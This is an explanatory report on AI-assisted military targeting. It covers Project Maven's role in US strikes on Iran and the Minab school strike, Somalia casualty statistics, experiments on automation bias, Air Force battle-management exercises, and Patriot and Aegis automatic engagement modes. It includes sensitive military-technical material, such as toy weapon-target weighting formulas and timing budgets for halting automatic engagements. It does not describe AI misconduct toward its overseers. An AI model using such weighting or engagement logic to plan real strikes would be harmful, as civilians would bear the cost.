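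A barracks or radar station that already has an entry in an intelligence database can go onto a list of proposed targets without a detection step. Staff used to spend hours preparing such lists, including assessing how each target fit the operation's aims. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that, before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes.

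The last step, assessment, is how a force finds out that an earlier step went wrong. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. An assistant may help a small staff get through more reports. But someone still has to establish that a missile hit the wrong building before anyone can correct the database entry or algorithm behind the mistake.

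### Matching weapons to targets

Hew writes that a force attacking moving targets usually keeps weapons waiting "just in case". With faster links, it could instead pick a weapon when the target appears, which wastes less but means choosing among many weapons very quickly. Software can make this choice by estimating factors such as delay, the chance of a hit or harm to civilians for each possible pair of weapon and target. It multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the results and looks for the set of pairs with the best total.

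In this invented example, which may not resemble Maven's method, a force wants to attack a missile launcher at the edge of a village and a radar in open desert. It has a ship's missile with a large warhead and an aircraft with a small bomb. The number of expected deaths is an average over many similar attacks, so it can be a fraction.

| Pair | Delay (minutes) | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
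| Missile on launcher | 5 | 0.6 |
| Bomb on radar | 20 | 0 |
| Bomb on launcher | 25 | 0.1 |
| Missile on radar | 10 | 0 |

Each weapon can go to only one target, which leaves two plans. In the fast plan, the missile goes to the launcher and the bomb to the radar, for a total delay of 25 minutes and 0.6 expected deaths. In the careful plan the weapons swap targets, for a total of 35 minutes and 0.1 expected deaths. The software picks the plan with the lower penalty:

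penalty = total delay + *w* × expected civilian deaths

The weight *w* is how many minutes of delay the force would accept to avoid one expected death. If *w* is 10, the fast plan scores 25 + 6 = 31 and the careful plan 35 + 1 = 36, so the software recommends the fast one. If *w* is 60, the scores are 61 and 41, and it recommends the careful one. The recommendation changes at *w* = 20, where both plans score 37.

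Both runs use the same targets, weapons and estimates. Whoever set *w* decided whether saving ten minutes was worth half an expected death. That is a command decision, even if an engineer makes it months earlier in a settings file. The approving officer can still refuse the fast plan, but if the screen shows only the top result, the officer may not know that a safer plan exists.

A commander could set a limit instead of a weight. A ban on any attack with more than 0.5 expected civilian deaths would rule out the fast plan, however urgent the targets were. The display could also show the second-best plan, with its delay and expected deaths. Both remedies are easy with two targets, but ten weapons can be assigned to ten targets, one to each, in 3,628,800 ways. Because the software chooses the plan with the best total, rejecting one pairing can change several others.

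Anyone reviewing such a choice afterwards would need a record of the estimates, the weights and the plans the software rejected. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa urged policymakers to ask whether an AI system's decisions allow that kind of audit, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Chapa also warned that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can substantially change its outputs. In the toy case with *w* at 18, the software picks the fast plan, but it would choose differently if the estimate for the missile on the launcher rose from 0.6 to 0.7 deaths.

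### How long each target gets

CSIS put US strikes on Iran at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks of war. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, spoke of 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day, which is within CSIS's range.

At 400 targets a day, a single approval desk working around the clock would have 3.6 minutes per target (1,440 minutes ÷ 400). Ten desks would have 36 minutes per target. These figures are only illustrative, because the real number of desks is not known. Rejected proposals also take time to review. If it took 500 proposals to produce 400 approved targets, the single desk would have 2.9 minutes per proposal.

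The same calculation can also show how many staff are needed to review each target properly. If a proper review takes one team two hours, 400 targets a day require 400 × 2 ÷ 24, or about 33 teams working at any moment, and perhaps three times as many to cover all shifts. If software nominates targets ten times faster and the number of reviewers stays the same, either a queue builds up or each review gets shorter.

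These figures measure working time per target, not how long a target spends in the process. The deliberate targeting cycle that Hew describes takes 24 hours and suits targets that don't move. An analyst has time to look for newer imagery of a bridge, but not of a launcher that is about to drive off. Dividing the first day of the war by its more than 1,000 targets would also mislead, because staff had prepared those targets beforehand. Planning time was the limit for those targets, and officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened it.

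More time helps only if the reviewer has information to check the recommendation against. An officer with 36 minutes and one outdated record is hardly better placed than one with four minutes. At the same September hearing, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

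### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. President Trump at first blamed Iran. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a US Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

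By March a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*, citing the New York Times, reports that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had generated the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the US database still classed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that new walls and entrances separated the school from the compound by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

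In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes, the Los Angeles Times reports, but in a system not connected to the main database that informs targeting. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old which did not show the school. Images of that age would date from around 2019, when the playground had been visible from space for at least a year, so either the images were older than reported, or they did show the school and nobody recognised it.

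Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. They found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and said this failure "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the investigators report, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

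The Pentagon has said only that its investigation continues. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were planning to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contain language meant to force the report's release.

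The evidence about AI's role is much weaker. It comes mostly from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and the many newspapers that repeated their account provide no further evidence for it. The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They could not say why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was to blame.

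The database already labelled the school as a naval facility, which is enough to explain the error. "AI bombed the school" could mean that computer vision mistook the building for a military one. Craig Jones of Newcastle University said in March that nobody could yet rule this out, but no later account supports it. The officials said that staff entered the site into Maven with the wrong label and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Their account does not make clear how much of the recommending the software did. If the software did score the site, changing the weights would not have helped, because a school recorded as a naval facility may get an expected civilian toll of zero, which stays zero at any weight.

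More plausibly, Maven did harm because of what people assumed about it. If staff thought the software was checking the age of the data, they had less reason to check it themselves, and nobody may have done so. Palantir's reply is consistent with this, since it amounts to saying that Maven was never supposed to make that check. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. That suggests that such a check was feasible and that staff had been relying on a feature Maven did not yet have.

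Even without Maven, the same record might have led to a strike on the school. The Revolutionary Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list, so a site classed as one of its facilities could also have made a shorter list compiled more slowly. The analyst's 2019 note was in a separate system, and a better-connected network might have brought it to someone's attention. But a staff that spent hours on its lists would have had more chances to ask when anyone had last looked at the site.

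The same officials said a human check had been missing. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten to one. These teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess whether noncombatants are present and suggest less risky ways to attack it. Their review was not mandatory but had become routine. No team member looked at the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to keep the teams out of planning. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error, though a painted playground was visible in current images of the area.

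### Early Maven in Somalia

One strike cannot show whether software of this kind generally makes attacks more or less dangerous to civilians. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an attempt to find out, based on the first years of Project Maven. They compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when the computer-vision algorithms arrived at a base there. The date comes from Manson's book and the counts from Airwars, which has tracked such strikes since 2007. The table uses figures from Bot Mutiny, and deaths per strike are calculated from them.

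| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and about 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. The evidence for a higher toll per strike is statistically weak. The share of strikes with reported casualties rose from about 14 to about 21 per cent, but if the strikes were independent and the underlying share had not changed, a gap that large would still appear by chance roughly one time in four or five.

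In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump had also reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the standard of proof for deciding whom to attack, and why, had "changed dramatically". US strikes surged that April. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military increasingly used private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the toll of each one.

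The new rules also make the comparison harder to interpret, because they already applied for about nine months of the "before" period. A clearer test would compare those nine months with the nine that followed, though it would include fewer strikes.

The deaths are also hard to count. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, its running tally since 2007, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from reports that Airwars rates as fair or that the US has confirmed, and 244 to 407 if every local allegation is included. The US military has confirmed five. The study's minimum for its four years is 104 (25 + 79), more than the tally's minimum of 91 for the whole campaign. The study therefore seems to include reports that Airwars grades as weaker, unless Airwars has since revised its grades. This need not distort the comparison if the mix of strong and weak reports was similar in both periods.

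*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), in the version published in The Intercept, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to advocates who claim it did, but the study could hardly have detected a reduction. The table could look the same if the algorithms had made each strike somewhat safer while the looser rules made each strike more dangerous. The growth in strikes fits one of Maven's purposes, finding more targets faster, but it also fits the new rules. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the role of AI is close to impossible to establish from the public record.

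The article carried no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir's spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the published reply does not address the figures.

To separate the effect of the software from that of the rules, researchers would need to know which strikes used the software, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this. It did so at least once, after strikes in Iraq in early 2024, when Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars calls this the first such public statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

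## How people judge machine recommendations under time pressure

Records of real strikes rarely show how much the software contributed to a mistake. Experiments can show this more clearly, because the researchers know the right answer and decide when the machine will be wrong. They can count how often people accept its wrong recommendations.

### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias, seen in the Gettysburg crew's trust in its IFF and Link 16, is related to complacency and loss of situational awareness. Complacent operators pay less attention over time, as when someone who has seen a system work for weeks looks at it less often. Operators lose situational awareness when they no longer know enough about what is happening to notice an error or take over. Complacency can cause this loss even if the operator has never accepted a bad recommendation.

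Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for instance by approving an attack on a bus that software has labelled a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, which was a risk for staff who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Most of the experiments below test only errors of commission, because it is easy to show people a wrong answer and count who accepts it.

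People can also rely too little on machines, rejecting advice that is more reliable than their own judgement. This is called algorithm aversion, and a remedy for automation bias can make it worse.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Respondents had to check the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, each respondent did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

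Respondents first gave their own answer. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI or a human analyst and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they know.

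These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they are not rates of automation bias. Respondents also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

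Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds (20 of 516), and civilians in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals (4.4 to 12.1 for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 for civilians) do not overlap.

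The cadets followed bad advice about half as often as the civilians, but it is less clear why. Kahn and colleagues credit military and AI training but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, although practice scores did not predict errors in the adjusted comparison. The cadets took the survey three years after the civilians, when many more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes.

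Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion looks unreliable, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and about four in nine came with AI advice, which makes roughly 524 rounds. The analysis has 516, close to that total. If so, a cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The result for wrong advice is more reliable, because only someone who started with the right answer can switch to the wrong one.

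### Less time and a good track record

In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who received AI advice switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But the researchers varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so this doesn't isolate the effect of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) isolates it in a pathology experiment, in which 28 participants made assessments with AI advice, with and without time pressure. An index of how heavily they relied on the advice rose by about an eighth under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54. If time pressure had no effect, a difference this large would turn up about one time in 60. Time pressure therefore probably increases reliance, though the increase here was modest.

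A run of correct advice may matter more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. To build credibility, the suggestions were right for the first ten images, but they were wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

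The cadets did far better than the radiologists, perhaps partly because they had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Targeting software often shows the AI's answer first. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) describes a simulated drone flight that does this by placing a marker over each object as it comes into view, red if the AI classifies it as a target and blue if not. People using such a display never judge an object without first seeing the AI's answer, so the aircraft experiments may understate how much they would rely on it.

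In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants also judged first. They sorted enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants reversed their identifications when the robot disagreed.

### From the laboratory to an operations room

These experiments are better evidence that people over-rely on machines than of how often they would do so in war. The problem would probably be worse in an operations room, partly because the aircraft survey's advice was wrong about half the time, whereas a fielded system might be wrong once in fifty recommendations, and operators would then trust it much more. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation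 whose accuracy varied.

Recommendations are also harder to check in war. The cadets could compare the wings with the features they had learned, but an officer looking at a satellite image of a building may have no way to confirm who is inside. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, users defer more to software as its output becomes harder to verify.

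Higher stakes do not necessarily make people more careful. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who faced higher stakes tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong, although the result was not firm. No experiment can ethically reproduce the stakes of a real strike. The West Point cadets, for example, earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course mark.

In other respects, targeting staff are better placed than most survey respondents to judge a recommendation. They know their subject better, work in teams and usually have more than ten seconds, even at the strike rates of the war with Iran. A team can catch an individual's mistake, but a junior analyst may hesitate to contradict a commander who agrees with the software. Respondents answered alone, so the surveys cannot show which effect is larger.

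### The case for machine advice

People also make bad plans without software. The US Air Force has compared crews working with and without it in a series of exercises in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams get two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons. A larger version in May 2026, called MASH, linked three tools so that one identified objects, the next matched weapons to them and the last drew up plans.

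| Exercise | Time with software | Time without | Quality of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, 2025 | about 8 seconds | about 16 minutes | "On par"; one tool's plans 70% valid |
| DASH 3, 2025 | under a minute | about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
| MASH, 2026 | five or six taskings in 50–60 minutes | one tasking in 50–60 minutes | No figures published |

*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force press release by Henley, reports the results of DASH 3, which are the most favourable to machines. It compares the best software with typical human performance. A fairer comparison would also include the typical tool or the best crew. The simulation did not fully include weather, so staff added airfield closures and delays by hand. Still, a gap of 49 percentage points is large, and crews who produce a workable plan only half the time would clearly benefit from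 help.

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the machines in DASH 2 generated 30 times as many options as people did. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that ran the exercise, gave a smaller ratio of ten plans to three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He added that not all the machine's plans were viable. One type of mistake was choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor. Breaking Defense (2025) points out that subtle errors like this take more expertise to catch than absurd ones.

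The Air Force has not published how many bad plans the crews caught, so DASH provides evidence about the software's plans but little about how well people judge them. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, quotes the research lead for the latest exercise, held in 2026, as saying that a well-designed tool frees up operators' mental resources, but gives no error rates. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, describes the Army's Ivy Sting exercises, in which AI nominates targets and a commander decides whether to fire, but also gives no figures on mistakes.

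Software can produce more options than a crew can check. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 97 per cent were viable, as with the best tool in DASH 3, about nine of the 300 would still be unworkable. Nobody would read all 300 in a battle, so the crew's choice would depend on which few the software put at the top.

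Human checking can also lower accuracy. Suppose software labels 100 objects as launchers or civilian vehicles and gets 90 right. A sceptical operator who corrects five of the ten errors but overrules nine of the 90 correct labels will be right 86 times, four fewer than an operator who accepts every label.

Whether the operator should check also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If all ten errors are civilian vehicles labelled as launchers, the sceptical operator spares five of them but lets nine launchers go for now. Many commanders would accept that trade, since they may get another chance at a launcher but cannot undo a strike on a civilian vehicle.

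### Two reviewers, one faulty input

One safeguard is to have a second person review each recommendation. If each reviewer misses 10 per cent of the software's errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 per cent of the errors (0.1 × 0.1).

Reviewers who read the same fused data are not independent. Suppose that 8 per cent of the software's errors come from a faulty input and look perfectly normal on the shared screen. Both reviewers will miss all of these, however careful they are. To miss 10 per cent overall, each must also miss about 2.2 per cent of the visible errors, which make up the other 92 per cent. The chance that both miss an error is then

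0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 0.0804, or about 8 per cent.

The second reviewer cuts the miss rate from 10 to 8 per cent instead of to 1, and adding more reviewers would never get it below 8. If a recent photograph from a separate source exposed half of the hidden errors, the rate would fall to about 4 per cent, so in this example one mediocre independent source helps more than any number of extra reviewers.

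In 1999, US planners meant to bomb a supply warehouse in Belgrade, but the coordinates were wrong and the strike hit the Chinese embassy about 500 yards away. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) attributes the error partly to faulty maps and partly to a review process that did not catch it.

Chained software tools do not provide independent checks either. In an arrangement like MASH's, the weapon-matching tool works from the identification tool's output, so if both treat a truck as a launcher, only the identification tool has assessed the truck.

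### Remedies

Showing uncertainty may help trained users. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. Matched civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate either way (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The researchers had randomised the advice, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other and the cadets had no good reason to trust it more. Officers might make the same mistake with a confidence score on a target. Such a score helps only if testing has shown that about eight in ten targets marked "80 per cent" are correct. Even then, a score for how well an image matches a launcher does not show whether a database entry is out of date.

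Adding an explanation is less promising, because a fluent one can make a wrong answer more convincing without giving the reader any new way to check it. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult questions, and explanations increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers from the model. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding a language model's analysis to another AI's predictions did not significantly change people's accuracy or reliance.

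**Requiring an independent source** directly addresses the problem of a shared faulty input. For the truck under the trees, the officer could ask for an image from another drone or a recent satellite pass, with the software's label hidden from whoever examines it. It can be hard to confirm that the source is separate, since a second database may have copied its entry from the first. The check also takes time, and sometimes no other sensor has a view of the target.

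**Inserting known false cases** would show whether reviewers are paying attention. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) cites a proposal to monitor people's dependence on AI through "reliance drills". Suppose a desk reviews 100 proposals a day, and one is wrong. Missed errors do not show up in the desk's records, so the commander cannot tell how well the reviewers are doing. If the staff add five false proposals a day, the reviewers will have seen 40 after eight days. If they catch 20, their miss rate is probably between 35 and 65 per cent, which is a rough estimate but enough to raise an alarm.

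It is less certain whether the drills also make reviewers better at catching real errors. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that seeing occasional errors keeps people alert, but this evidence is indirect. The false cases would have to resemble real mistakes, such as recommending an infrared weapon for a target under cloud, because reviewers can spot absurd ones without much attention. The software would also have to block any false case that a reviewer approved, so that it could not become an order to fire.

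There is some evidence that **training** helps. The cadets did better than civilians, and in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of 20 radiology residents, those at the higher training level had about a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias. But the sample was very small, and Dratsch's experienced radiologists still did badly. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a little AI background relied on AI more than people with almost none, so a short familiarisation course could make automation bias worse. Operators in DASH 3 reported that their trust grew over the exercise, which the Air Force presents as a success. To judge that, the Air Force would also need to know whether the operators had become better at telling good plans from bad.

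The evidence for **slower approval** is mixed. The pathology experiment suggests that removing time pressure reduces reliance somewhat. In *Raising the Stakes*, people who took longer rejected more of the AI's wrong advice but also more of its right advice. That doesn't prove that a compulsory delay would have either effect, since people may take longer over cases they already doubt.

Fast software could offset the delay caused by checking, because a crew that gets a plan in one minute instead of 19 has 18 minutes left to check it. At MASH, the time saved went to more taskings. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in that time with the tool, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). That leaves roughly 8 to 12 minutes for each, including any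 checking. A commander who wanted more checking would have to limit the number of taskings, or set a minimum time for each and specify what the crew must look up in that time.

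## Who is allowed to fire, and who can stop it

Carefully checking a recommendation matters only if someone with authority acts on the result. Armed forces divide that authority. Engagement authority is the delegated right to order an attack on a given class of target. The right to label a track friendly or hostile is separate and often belongs to someone else. Under U.S. Army doctrine, Army officers command the Army's air-defence units, but the units fire under the directives of a joint commander, who may come from another service.

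A standing order called a weapons-control status tells units how sure they must be of a target's identity before they fire.

| Status | What a unit may fire at |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything it has not identified as friendly |
| Weapons tight | Only what it has identified as hostile |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a direct order |

A unit may fire at an "unknown" aircraft under weapons free but not under weapons tight. A commander who changes the status from tight to free therefore endangers any friendly jet that is classed as "unknown" because its transponder is broken.

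Rules of engagement add further conditions, such as what counts as hostile intent. Self-defence is an exception to most of these limits. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, it is a right inherent in all rules of engagement, and the special instructions for each operation specify whether a unit may also fire to defend others.

Armed forces still mistake friendly aircraft for hostile ones. On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected. A former pilot told the magazine that a silent transponder would not have justified firing without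 a sign of hostile intent.

Technology and Society describes a 1994 case in which the people with the authority to fire lacked the knowledge they needed to use it. A controller on a US surveillance aircraft cleared two Army Black Hawk helicopters into a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Another controller on the same aircraft, who was talking to F-15 pilots, did not know this. The pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard.

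### How a rule becomes a software setting

The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, a ground-based air and missile defence system, can both carry out parts of this process automatically. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two systems' settings.

| Aegis setting | Patriot setting | What the software does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification doctrine | Automatic identification | Labels tracks by location, speed, IFF and other clues | Decides what to do about them |
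| Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement | Picks out threats and alerts the crew | Fires |
| Auto-Special | Automatic engagement | Fires at threats that meet set criteria | Can halt the engagement |

The last row describes a human on the loop, but Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, has called its arrangement a "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

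Software needs numbers to apply a written rule. Suppose the rule allows a battery to fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. An engineer might define such a missile as anything that flies faster than 200 metres per second, is descending, is heading within five degrees of the battery and does not answer IFF. With these invented numbers, a friendly jet coming in to land with a broken transponder could meet all four conditions. Raising the minimum speed to 500 metres per second would exclude the jet, but also any slower missile. Whoever chooses the numbers therefore also decides which aircraft the crew may shoot at, even though the written rule mentions only missiles.

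Some settings are much easier to change than others. A Patriot crew can switch modes at the console. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, as Kahn and colleagues point out, and changing that was up to the Army. The logic for when to fire was built into the system. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an engineer at the main contractor telling him they had adapted it from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been a threat, whereas Patriot works in airspace that friendly aircraft also use. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, writes that its automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points where operators could influence it.

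Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and calls for certification before the military awards a contract. That is a good reason to test the firing logic early. But commanders can still change who may fire and when, as they did twice with Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

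### How long a person has to say no

Under control by negation, a subordinate or machine acts unless a superior forbids it. The Navy gave this freedom to its fighter crews after the 1978 exercise, and an automatic engagement mode gives it to software. It leaves a person in control only if a refusal can arrive in time:

time to spare = time to impact − (time to detect, display, understand and send a stop order + time the weapon needs)

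In an illustrative case, a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. The missile will reach the ship in 83 seconds. The delays in the table are assumptions.

| Step | Seconds used | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Software forms and classifies a track | 10 | 73 |
| The display alerts the operator | 3 | 70 |
| The operator works out what is happening | 25 | 45 |
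| A stop order reaches the launcher | 5 | 40 |
| The interceptor launches and reaches the missile | 20 | 20 |

The operator has 20 seconds to spare, perhaps enough for one radio call to ask whether the object is a friendly jet. If the captain wants time to fire a second interceptor in case the first misses, that uses up the 20 seconds. If a distant headquarters must decide, receiving the report takes 15 seconds and sending the answer takes another 15, which leaves the ship 10 seconds short. A missile flying twice as fast would arrive in about 42 seconds, before the ship could complete the steps in the table, which take 63.

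Even the 20 seconds depend on the system waiting until the last useful moment to fire. If it fires as soon as it has classified the track, at 10 seconds, the interceptor arrives at about 30 seconds. Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, but here the operator does not understand the alert until 38 seconds, so the order would come too late.

Technology and Society explains that defensive systems are authorized to launch partly because people take about half a second to see a problem and react. That delay matters a great deal when a missile is a few seconds away. But in the example, understanding the alert takes 50 times as long, so a clearer display would help more than faster reflexes.

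### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries went to Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, judged their missile defence a substantial success. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. The batteries also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members.

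The first was a British Tornado, ZG710, returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the jet began its descent at about 18,000 feet, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no answer and fired, killing both airmen instantly.

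The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, but were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

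The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They needed to decide that quickly only if the object was a missile, and they still had to find out whether it was.

The inquiry describes the battery as operating autonomously, meaning it was largely cut off from other units. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery, which had voice and data links. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

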